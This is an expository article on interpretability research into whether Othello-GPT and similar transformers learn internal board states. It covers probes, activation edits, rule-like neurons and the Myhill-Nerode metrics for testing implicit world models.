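# Approximate internal boards in game-playing networks and how adversarial play exposes them

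## Board games as a test of learned world models

In neural network research, a world model is a network's internal representation of the state of its domain and how that state changes. Board games are a convenient place to look for one because the rules fix the correct position after every move, so a short program can check a network's output, and researchers can generate as many games as they need. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The network never received a board or the rules, but given the start of a game, it almost always predicts a legal next move.

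That record has two possible explanations. The network may reconstruct the position after each move, as a blindfolded player would, and derive the legal moves from it. Or it may compute some simpler quantity that gives the same answer in nearly every position. Measuring how often the network's moves are legal in ordinary games hardly separates the two explanations, because the two methods give different answers only in positions that ordinary games seldom reach. An opponent can deliberately steer the game toward those positions.

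### The rules of Othello, and a board that ignores them

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Black moves first. A player may place a disc only where it flanks at least one opposing disc, meaning that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs runs from the new disc to another of the player's discs. Every flanked disc then flips to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

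Suppose Black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black, and White has one disc left, on E4. White can reply on C4, C6 or E6.

A program that records who placed each disc but ignores flips would still have D5 as white after the same opening. It would correctly allow C4 and E6, miss C6, and allow three illegal moves (B5, D3 and F5). The *true state* is the actual position under the rules. A *proxy state* is a simpler quantity, like this unflipped board, that gives the same answers as the true state in some or most positions and different answers in the rest.

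The unflipped board is a poor proxy for the real one, but it predicts the real one better than one might expect. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on simple facts about the move list, chiefly which player had placed each disc and how long ago, without simulating flips. The classifiers correctly identified the state of about 80% of squares, though much of that accuracy came from empty squares, which are easy to identify. On occupied squares, they were correct 64% of the time.

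The true state can also include facts not visible on the board. In chess, two games may reach the same arrangement of pieces while only one still permits castling, the joint move of king and rook that is forbidden once either has moved. A milder case occurs in Othello, where the move lists given to Othello-GPT do not mark passes, so the network has to infer from the position that the same player is moving twice.

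### From a game to a prediction

Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token, a symbol in the network's vocabulary, so a game becomes a sequence of up to 60 tokens. The four centre squares need no token because they are occupied from the start. Nothing in this vocabulary indicates that C4 is next to C5 or what colour any disc is.

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), one of the recent papers that still use it as a test case, gives its size as eight layers and 25.3 million parameters. The network first turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier moves to these vectors, and then a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately and adds the result. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and the numbers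 in it at a given layer are among the network's activations. A final step converts the last vector into a probability for each of the 60 squares. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the move that actually came next.

Li and colleagues trained one copy of their network on championship games, drawn from a pool of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. In the synthetic games, good moves are no more likely than bad ones, so the network gains nothing by learning strategy. Across every step of games held back from training, the synthetic model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. The two training sets differ in both size and strategy, so the gap between the trained models can't be attributed to either difference alone.

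To test whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and trained a new model on 20 million of the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, which memorising whole sequences cannot explain. However, the test does not rule out that the model relied on rules of thumb, and some positions that follow C5 also arise through other move orders.

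### Reading a board with a probe

Li and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations at one layer and labels a square, here as black, white or empty. To train the probes, they ran the frozen network on many partial games, recorded its activations, and computed the correct boards with a program. They then used supervised learning to train the probes to predict those boards from the activations, and measured the error rate on positions held out of training. The *decoded board* is the board the probe produces, and the *internal board* is the part of the activations that carries information about the position. The two can differ because a probe may miss information that is present or combine information that the network never combined.

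A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the largest:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where x is the activation vector and W the matrix of learned weights. Linear probes did badly. Their error on the synthetic model never fell below 20%, not much better than the 27% or so on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then used a nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer between input and output. Its error fell to 1.7% on the synthetic model, against 26.2% on the untrained one. For the championship model the best figure was 9.4%.

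The comparison with an untrained network matters because even random weights preserve some information about which moves occurred. An error of 1.7% over 64 squares still averages about one wrong square per position. The nonlinear probe may also itself have computed the board, a standing objection to such probes that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats for this experiment.

### Editing the board

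Li and colleagues answered the objection with interventions, editing the activations to see whether the network's output changed accordingly. In the position after C5, for instance, one could edit the activations until the probe classifies D5 as white again. If the network derives its moves from the internal board, it should then stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5, even though the move list has not changed.

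The edit works by gradient descent. In training a probe, the activations stay fixed and the probe's weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the activations change:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

B′ is the desired board, 𝓛 measures how far the probe's output is from it, and α sets the size of each step. Editing a single layer is seldom enough, because later layers also draw on activations that still encode the old board. Li and colleagues show a case in which the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour. They therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last. In one example, they change the disc on E6 from white to black, and the network's predictions shift to the moves that are legal on the edited board.

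They tested this systematically with 1,000 such edits on positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 on positions that it cannot. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors per case for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without the edit, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. The unreachable positions are the stronger evidence because no training game contained them, so the network cannot have stored the right answers, and it still produced moves that fit the edited board.

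### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probe had failed because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same synthetic model to classify squares as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% with black and white labels to as much as 99.6%.

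Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each with the colours swapped. If one direction in the activations stands for "mine", a black disc lies along that direction on Black's turn and along the opposite direction on White's. A linear probe for "black" then fails because it has to fit both cases with one set of weights. A nonlinear probe can combine the direction with information about whose turn it is.

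Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the 80% achievable from disc placement alone, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. With relative labels, a linear probe reached 99% against a corresponding baseline of 81%, a gain that requires information about flips.

A linear code also allows a much simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream at each layer, with no gradient descent. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per case, against 2.72 with no edit. They also found a linear signal for which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it shifted the predictions too, though less accurately (0.486 errors against 1.686).

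If the network first computes the board and then the moves, the full board should be correct at an earlier layer than the list of legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from around move 30 this order is sometimes reversed, and more often as the game goes on. As the board fills, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that does not need the whole board may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so they suggested that the network has several ways of finding legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as two steps, updating the board and then predicting from it, though each step may consist of many narrow rules of thumb.

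### Other models and other rules

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks with between one and eight layers. Linear probes with relative labels reached 99.5% accuracy on the largest network. Unlike earlier interventions, theirs compared two possible next moves. They edited the activations after one move so that the probe's output matched the board the other move would produce, then checked whether the network's predictions changed to match. The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two layers, although the probe was near its most accurate there.

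A network with four layers and one attention head behaved much like the full-sized network. The smallest network, with one layer and one head, still chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could also decode a board from one-layer networks, but editing that board did not steer the predictions, so accurately decoding a board is weak evidence that the network uses it.

The finding also holds when the rules change. The board depends on both the moves and the flipping rule, so the same list of moves produces different boards under different rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on several variants of Othello, both separately and mixed together, and linear probes that classify squares as mine, yours or empty worked on each variant.

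*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the move-prediction test to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. With the full synthetic set, each chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

Instead of probing for the board, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how well the two matched after mapping. For models trained on synthetic games, the similarity ranged from about 73% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence of a learned board than probes provide, which seems too generous because the method never compares the models with the true board state. Two models that relied on the same proxy would also match. The compared models were also trained on only 20,000 games, after which their moves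 on synthetic games were still illegal roughly 24% to 38% of the time. The move-prediction results are a solid replication, but the alignment results give little evidence about whether the shared representation is correct.

### Soundness

An average error rate leaves open whether a model has the rules right. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, define a stricter standard. Let s be a sequence of moves and W(s) the set of its *valid continuations*, the next moves that the rules allow. A sequence is valid if each of its moves is a valid continuation of the moves before it. Let m(s) be the move the model chooses after s, for example the one to which it gives the highest probability. The model is *sound* if

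$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every valid } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \emptyset$$

The definition of soundness covers every sequence, so a single failure refutes it, even in a sequence that occurs once in a billion random games. Othello-GPT is not sound by this standard. Garg ran the released synthetic model on 1,000 random games, and it chose a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, failing in 34. Its success rate dropped from 99.94% to 98.67% after a pass.

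Soundness requires less than full agreement with the rules. A model that always made the same safe choice among ten legal moves could be sound while giving the other nine no probability. A *complete* model can generate every valid sequence. Balogh and Jelasity require only soundness, citing theoretical results that no learner can be certain of becoming both sound and complete from examples alone, even for quite simple formal languages, but that soundness is attainable in principle under reasonable assumptions.

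The definition also covers only outputs. A network might have the wrong colour for a disc that affects no legal move and still choose a legal move. It might also represent the board perfectly and derive an illegal move from it. An illegal move therefore proves that there is an error, but not whether the error is in the network's board or in how it derives moves from that board.

### Networks that receive the board

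Othello-GPT and the chess models trained on move lists have to infer the position, but most game-playing programs do not. Li and colleagues draw this contrast with AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go through self-play and whose designers built in the structure of the board and the rules. Such a program cannot lose track of the pieces the way a move-list model can. It still has to work out facts that the board implies but does not display, such as whether a group of stones in Go can escape capture, and it can rely on a proxy for those facts too.

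## How a network computes an approximate board from a list of moves

A conventional Othello program keeps one board in memory and updates it after each move. Othello-GPT cannot do the same, because of the order in which a transformer computes. Let $h_{t,l}$ be the activation vector at move t after layer l, with the eight layers numbered 0 to 7. Each layer works only from the vectors that the layer below produced for the current move and the earlier ones:

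$$h_{t,l} = F_l(h_{1,l-1},\, h_{2,l-1},\, \dots,\, h_{t,l-1})$$

Suppose the board after move 20 is complete only at the output of layer 5. At move 21, layer 5 cannot use that board because it reads the output of layer 4, so the first layer that can use it is layer 6. If layer 6 then completes the board for move 21, the first layer that can use that board at move 22 is layer 7. Each update needs a later layer than the one before, so an eight-layer network can chain at most eight updates, while an Othello game has up to 60 moves.

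Which discs a move flips depends on the colours around it, which depend on earlier flips. A component that worked out flips exactly would need its own results from the previous move, but those are available only to later layers. So the network has to rebuild the board at every move from unfinished earlier results.

In 2024, a group of researchers studied how Othello-GPT computes its board from a list of moves. Their working notes, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* and *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describe two of the circuits they found. Their best guess was that the network adds up many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares and right most of the time, rather than using a general procedure for updating a board. They could not rule out that it also contains a more compact algorithm.

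### Which squares are occupied

Discs never leave an Othello board, so apart from the four centre squares, a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the move list. To find how the network tracks this, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* measures how much each component adds along the direction that a linear probe uses for "this square is empty".

The latest move's token vector already encodes that its square is not empty. Each layer's feed-forward network also has 2,048 units, called neurons. In layer 0, one neuron for each of the 60 playable squares appears to activate only when that square is the latest move, and to push the network's representation of the square away from "empty". Neuron 1442 does this for B3. These neurons look redundant, and the note's author suspects that the network has spare capacity.

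Attention heads supply information about the earlier moves. One head in layer 0 copies information mainly from the previous move, and another from the move before that. Other heads in the layer spread their attention over all the earlier moves of one player. The detailed analysis covers only the two most recent moves, and the account of older moves is extrapolated from the attention patterns. By the end of layer 0, the probe can roughly identify which squares are empty.

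### Whose disc is on them

The same division of attention between the two players appears throughout the network. Hazineh and colleagues found some heads that attend to the moves of the player about to move and others that attend to the opponent's. According to *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a forum post on the network's circuits, most of the network's attention heads fall into one of these two types. They attend to moves from the whole game in the early layers and concentrate on the most recent moves in later layers.

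This identifies who placed each disc, which gives the network the unflipped board from the earlier example. To account for flips as well, the network needs some version of the previous boards.

A network can compute a provisional board from a list of moves. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces an example. After move 6 of a game, a component in layer 1 already marks the disc on one square as "mine". An attention head in layer 2 copies that label forward to move 8. The label needs no adjustment because the same player makes both moves, so a disc that is "mine" at move 6 is still "mine" at move 8 unless it has been flipped in between. If a label is copied from the opponent's turn, "mine" and "yours" must be swapped.

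The copied labels can be out of date, and feed-forward neurons then revise them. When the 2024 group applied a probe after every layer, the labels of individual squares often switched back and forth through layers 0 to 4 before settling around layer 5. We would expect this if many fallible rules contributed in turn. However, some of the switching may come from the probe itself, since the group trained it only on layer 6.

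### One rule in full

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows one of these rules from input to output. It belongs to neuron 421 in layer 1:

*If a player has just moved on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

The note labels the rows A to H from the top and the columns 0 to 7, so these four squares run down one column from the top edge. Black starts on D4 and E3 and White on D3 and E4, a mirror image of the starting position given earlier.

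Here "theirs" means the colour of the player who just played A4. If that move flanked two discs down the column, then B4 and C4 have flipped to that player's colour, and D4 must already have had it, since a disc of that colour has to close the line. All three squares are then "theirs", as the rule predicts. But the rule doesn't use the colour of any disc. It is based on the assumption that a move on A4 with discs below it probably captured them.

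Even the check that B4 is occupied uses the move list rather than a board. Neuron 377 in layer 0 activates when a player moves on A4 before B4 has appeared in the list, and it suppresses neuron 421. If B4 has appeared, three attention heads stop neuron 377 from activating. The author did not trace the matching check for C4.

Neuron 421 also shares its function with other neurons. In the position that led to its discovery, the probe's output for C4 was ambiguous after layer 0 and correctly "theirs" after layer 1. Neuron 421 supplied about 37% of that shift, and two more neurons that also push squares in that column towards "theirs" supplied roughly another 30%.

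It takes only eight moves to reach a position in which the rule is wrong. Black and White play, in turn, C3, C4, F5, C2, B3, D2, B4 and A4, all of them legal. The board is then as follows, with B for Black and W for White (everything outside these rows and columns is empty):

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | · | · | W | · |
| **B** | · | W | B | · |
| **C** | W | B | B | · |
| **D** | W | W | B | · |
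| **E** | · | B | B | · |
| **F** | · | · | · | B |

White's move on A4 was legal because it flanked the black disc on B3 diagonally against the white disc on C2, so B3 flipped. Down the column from A4 are four black discs and then an empty square, F4. None of these discs flip because there is no white disc at the other end of the line. Black is now to move, so B4, C4 and D4 are "mine". But A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are occupied, so the rule wrongly pushes all three squares towards "theirs".

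Positions like this are not especially rare. In 13 of the 50 games in the note's test set, at least one of B4 and C4 did not end up in the mover's colour after A4. In six of those games, one of the two squares was empty and neuron 421 correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, it activated and had an effect in the wrong direction, so it was wrong in seven of its 44 activations, or about one in six.

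The network usually corrects the error. In all seven games the decoded board eventually had the right colour, once by layer 1, four times by layer 3 and twice by layer 4. The note does not identify what made the correction, but the eight-move game suggests a possible source. One move earlier, Black played B4 and flipped C4 and D4, and the early layers at that move may already have labelled all three discs as Black's. From layer 2 onwards, attention heads can copy those labels forward. Neurons that respond to other features of the position can add to them, and the final label depends on the sum.

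This arrangement can work even when each rule is unreliable, as long as the rules do not make the same mistakes together. If several rules err in the same direction and there is too little evidence against them, the wrong disc stays on the internal board.

### From the board to legal moves

The 2024 group counted 1,036 "board patterns", meaning lines of discs that make a particular move legal. That count evidently includes moves on all 64 squares. Excluding the four centre squares, where no one can ever move, leaves 960, so the coverage figures below may slightly understate what the network can do.

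To test whether individual neurons detect these patterns, the group treated each neuron as a classifier whose output is positive when its activation passes a threshold. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its positive outputs that are correct with the share of true cases it detects (1 is perfect). Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 at detecting a set of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the F1 cutoff to 0.9 and including neurons that serve several moves raised coverage to 90.6%.

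A neuron that detects a pattern might not affect the output, so the group also ablated these neurons: they removed a neuron's contribution and reran the network. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other squares by 0.03%. The effect falls mostly on the associated move but is small, as it would be if several neurons supported each move.

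In the last layer, ablating a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by 15% on average, so these neurons lower the probability of legal moves. The group's explanation is that the training games consist of random legal moves, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Without the last-layer neurons, a move that many earlier neurons promote would end up too probable.

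Some neurons, such as neuron 18 in layer 0, respond to the move number rather than the position. The move number is useful because no one can reach a corner in the first few moves, and moves to corners and edges become more likely later. It is a proxy, since it helps indicate which moves are probably legal without giving any information about the discs on the board.

These steps overlap. When the group applied the network's final conversion step to the output of earlier layers, the scores of legal moves rose gradually from the start, well before the internal board had settled. Among illegal moves, empty squares next to a disc scored higher than the rest. This suggests another rule of thumb, because a legal move must touch an existing disc, though not every move that touches one is legal.

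### Extracting the rules automatically

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, from November 2025, uses decision trees to replace the manual tracing of neurons, which took a ten-page note for neuron 421. A decision tree predicts a value from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Here the value is a neuron's activation, and the questions concern the contents of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The researchers trained one tree per neuron on 6,000 games, with at most four questions in a row. Each path through a tree that ends in a high activation can be written as a rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which describes a legal move on C0.

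In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Rule-like neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6, where the network computes legal moves. When the team replaced the activations of such neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the team used the neurons' average activations instead, so the trees must capture much of what the neurons contribute.

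The team also tested whether individual patterns depend on particular neurons. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did.

| Effect of ablation on the legal move | Linked pattern | Other pattern |
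|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |
| Fell below 1%, excluding the central 4×4 squares | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

The paper's headline claim of an effect five to ten times as strong comes from the strictest thresholds. On average, the linked pattern lost less than twice as much probability as the other one. In roughly seven cases out of ten, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after every neuron that the trees had linked to the pattern was removed. The team acknowledges that something else in the network was also supporting the move.

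Part of the gap may come from the trees' limited depth. A pattern with n flanked discs has n + 2 conditions: the target square is empty, the next n squares hold the opponent's discs, and the square after them holds the player's own. Each path through a tree can test at most four conditions, so it can't fully check a line with more than two flanked discs.

### Evidence against one rule per neuron

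Readable rules explain how the network computes legal moves better than they explain how it computes the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposed a specific set of rules by which feed-forward neurons might determine which discs a move flips, tested it, and found that it was wrong. The post treats this as only mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out interpretable rules, which seems right because a different set of rules might have passed the test.

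The automatic method has a similar limit. More than half the neurons in layer 5 did not reach its 70% threshold, and the early layers, which build the board, had fewer rule-like neurons. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also points to circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not work as rules about a position. The information may be spread across groups of neurons, so examining them one at a time could miss it. Neuron 421 is a well-documented example of how the network revises a board, but no one has shown that most of the board comes from neurons like it.

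A network that uses many local rules may still have learned the general rule of Othello. Compiling an ordinary program for parallel hardware turns a loop into many small checks that run side by side, and the loop is no longer visible in the result. A transformer has to handle Othello in this way, because it cannot run one flanking test 60 times in a row and needs a copy for each part of the board. If all the copies followed from a single short description, it would be fair to say that the network had learned the rule. Neuron 421 does not fit that description, because it ignores the colours that the real rule depends on, and the group found that its rule does not carry over to other parts of the board.

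Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue from a survey of such research that language models often run crude heuristics and more principled circuits in parallel. The 2024 findings do not rule this out for Othello-GPT.

### Shortcuts in simpler systems

Not every way around step-by-step computation is approximate. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied the general problem. They consider any system with a finite number of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the next input:

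$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Othello has this form, where q is the position and the player to move, and σ is the move. A *shortcut* is a network that computes the correct states for a sequence of length T with far fewer than T layers. A shortcut provably always exists with a number of layers proportional to log T.

A network can combine moves before applying them to a board state. One layer merges each move with its neighbour into a single two-move change, the next layer merges those into four-move changes, and so on. Six such layers cover 64 moves, more than an Othello game has, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

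Depth therefore doesn't rule out an exact solution of this kind, but width is a harder constraint. The effect of a series of Othello moves depends on the starting board, so a complete description of that effect would have to cover every possible starting board. In the proof, the length of the network's vectors grows in proportion to the number of states. An Othello board has up to 3⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 3 × 10³⁰ (though play can't reach most of them), while Othello-GPT's vectors have 512 entries. A more compact exact solution might exist, but this theorem does not provide one that would fit.

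In systems with few states, transformers do learn something like the doubling method. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow three or five objects through as many as 100 rearrangements. If $a_t$ is the rearrangement at step t, then in some of the models the vector at layer l behaved as though it held the combined effect of the last $2^l$ steps:

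$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1} \cdots a_t$$

Other models first computed the parity of the arrangement, that is, whether an odd or even number of swaps leads to it. Parity is easy to compute and rules out half the possible arrangements. A slower process then found the right one among the rest. The team saw no sign of step-by-step simulation in any model. The order of the training data alone could determine which of the two methods a model learned, and models that relied on parity generally did worse on longer sequences. Both kinds could be almost perfect on sequences of the trained length, so a high score there did not show which method a model had learned.

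Liu and colleagues showed that a shortcut can be nearly perfect on inputs like those in training and still fail on others. They trained transformers on sequences of 100 inputs from a range of small systems, and the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on each system. One system was a switch that is either on or off, and each 1 in the input toggles it. A recurrent network, which carries its state from step to step, can flip a bit whenever it reads a 1. A transformer can instead add up all the 1s at once. To get the state from that total, it has to learn separately which totals are odd. About half the inputs in training were 1s, so totals far from 50 rarely occurred. When the researchers changed the share of 1s, the transformers' accuracy fell, while recurrent networks stayed perfect.

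### Where the remaining errors may come from

The 2024 group conjectured that Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves might similarly come from unusual positions that its learned rules handle badly. They had not examined the positions where the network fails, but proposed doing so as future work.

*From States to Dynamics* reports a measurement that is at least compatible with this explanation. Averaged over 1,000 games, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves rises with the move number and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Late positions come after more flips and have longer lines of discs, so more rules have to agree. But they also leave fewer legal moves, which could raise the probability given to illegal ones for unrelated reasons.

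The drop in accuracy that Garg measured after a pass may come from how some attention heads separate the two players' moves. These heads seem to rely largely on position, attending to every second move, which selects one player's moves as long as the players alternate. After a pass, one player moves twice in a row, so every second move belongs to one player before the pass and to the other after it. A head that relied on this pattern alone would then confuse "mine" and "yours" for part of the game. The network usually handles passes correctly, so it must compensate somehow, and Garg's figures do not show whether these heads cause the failures.

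## Why high average accuracy can hide a wrong board

A probe that labels 99% of squares correctly may still get nearly half of all boards wrong. An Othello board has 64 squares, so if errors occurred independently, the probability of a completely correct board would be

$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

At the 99.6% that Nanda and colleagues reached with their linear probe, it would be about 0.77.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one mistake about a capture can mislabel a whole line of discs, as with neuron 421. An accuracy of 99% means 0.64 wrong squares per board on average. The same average could mean that 64% of boards are faulty, if each faulty board has exactly one wrong square, or about 21%, if each has three.

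The share of legal moves is a similarly weak guide to rare faults. Suppose a network fails at random in one position in 10,000. The chance of meeting such a position in a 60-move game is $1 - 0.9999^{60}$, or about 0.6%. The chance that a test on 10,000 random positions misses the fault is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. A tester needs about 30,000 independent positions for a 95% chance of seeing it.

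These odds apply only when nobody is choosing the positions. If the network always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent who finds one line of play that leads to the fault can repeat it in every game. A fault that random play reaches in 0.6% of games then appears in all of them.

### A model with no information about the board

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each of which holds n discs. Players can choose any column that isn't full, and they continue until the whole grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column.

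Now take a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the players have done so far. It contains no information about the board. But when n is 1,000, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states in which no column is full is

$$\left(\tfrac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

In all of those states every column is legal, so the model cannot choose an illegal move. It would score above 99% on a test that sampled states evenly.

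An opponent can expose the model's error by always playing in column 1. The model adds a disc there on one turn in seven, so the column gains 8/7 discs per round on average and fills up after about 875 rounds, a quarter of the way through the game. From then on, the model chooses a full column on at least one turn in seven.

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model predicts exactly the right set of valid next moves after every valid sequence, it also gets the set of valid longer sequences right, because a sequence is valid when each of its moves is. This result holds only for exact prediction, and in cumulative Connect-4 a model can come within 1% of that without representing any of the state.

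### Separating positions by what can follow

If single moves are not enough to separate two positions, longer sequences may be. Consider two of Black's four possible first moves in Othello, C5 and D6, on the board with Black on D4 and E5. They lead to different boards, since one has a black disc on C5 and the other has it on D6. White's legal replies are the same on both, and so are Black's legal moves after two of those replies:

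| White's reply | Black's legal moves if Black opened C5 | Black's legal moves if Black opened D6 |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3 | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3 |
| E6 | F3, F4, F5, F6, F7 | F3, F4, F5, F6, F7 |
| C6 | C7, D6, E3, F4 | B6, C5, E3, F4 |

A network that confused the two boards would make no error on White's next move. The confusion could cause an error one move later, but only if White replied C6.

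The general principle is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. It implies that if two states differ in any way that matters to the rules, some sequence of one or more further moves, called a *suffix*, is valid from one state and not from the other. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this suffix is short.

Vafa and colleagues divide the suffixes for a pair of states into two groups. The *Myhill–Nerode interior* contains the suffixes valid from both states:

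$$\mathrm{MNI}(q_1,q_2) = L(q_1)\cap L(q_2)$$

The *Myhill–Nerode boundary* contains the suffixes that are valid from the first state but not the second, and that first separate the two at their last move:

$$\mathrm{MNB}(q_1,q_2) = \{a_1\dots a_k \in L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2) : a_1\dots a_j \in \mathrm{MNI}(q_1,q_2)\ \text{for all}\ 1 \le j<k\}$$

The moves C4, C6 and E6 are valid from both the board after C5 and the board after D6, so they belong to the interior. The shortest members of the boundary are C6 followed by C7 and C6 followed by D6, which are valid only after C5. The interior can be much larger in other cases. For one pair of cumulative Connect-4 boards, Vafa and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10²⁷ suffixes of length 29 that are valid from both.

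### Compression and distinction

Comparing a model with the rules also requires the set of suffixes that the model accepts. Transformers give every move some probability above zero, so Vafa and colleagues set a threshold ε, usually 0.01. The model accepts a suffix after sequence $s$ if it gives each move in the suffix a probability above ε. $L^m(s)$ is the set of suffixes the model accepts after $s$, and $\mathrm{MNB}^m(s_1,s_2)$ is the boundary computed from $L^m(s_1)$ and $L^m(s_2)$.

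The *distinction* measures concern two sequences, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to different states, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also treats as separating the two:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\mathrm{MNB}(q_1,q_2)\cap (L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|\mathrm{MNB}(q_1,q_2)|}$$

Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really does separate the states:

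$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\mathrm{MNB}^m(s_1,s_2)\cap (L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2))|}{|\mathrm{MNB}^m(s_1,s_2)|}$$

A model that made identical predictions after C5 and after D6 would have a recall of zero for that pair. The uniform Connect-4 model would have a recall of zero for every pair of different states. A large interior no longer raises its score, because neither formula gives credit for suffixes that both states allow.

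The *compression* measure tests whether a model treats two sequences that lead to the same state as equivalent. In Othello, the sequences C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce the same board with White to move. The same suffixes are legal after both, so the model should accept the same suffixes after both. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 suffixes that the model accepts after one sequence and check whether it accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if all 30 pass and 0 if any fails. Sampling can miss a discrepancy, so it can only overstate the model's score.

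### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues first applied these measures to a street map, where a person can look at the result. They used taxi rides from New York City records and represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contains an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. As with Othello-GPT, the model never receives the map. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

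The transformers were trained on three versions of the data: the shortest route for each ride, shortest routes with random delays added to the streets, and random walks. Models trained on the first version had 89 million parameters, and those trained on the other two had 1.5 billion.

| Training data | Top choice is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
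|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three models perform almost equally well on the usual tests. All nearly always choose a legal turn, and a linear probe can usually identify the current intersection. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But on the new measures, the two models trained on sensible routes do badly, and the random-walk model treats two routes to the same place differently about half the time.

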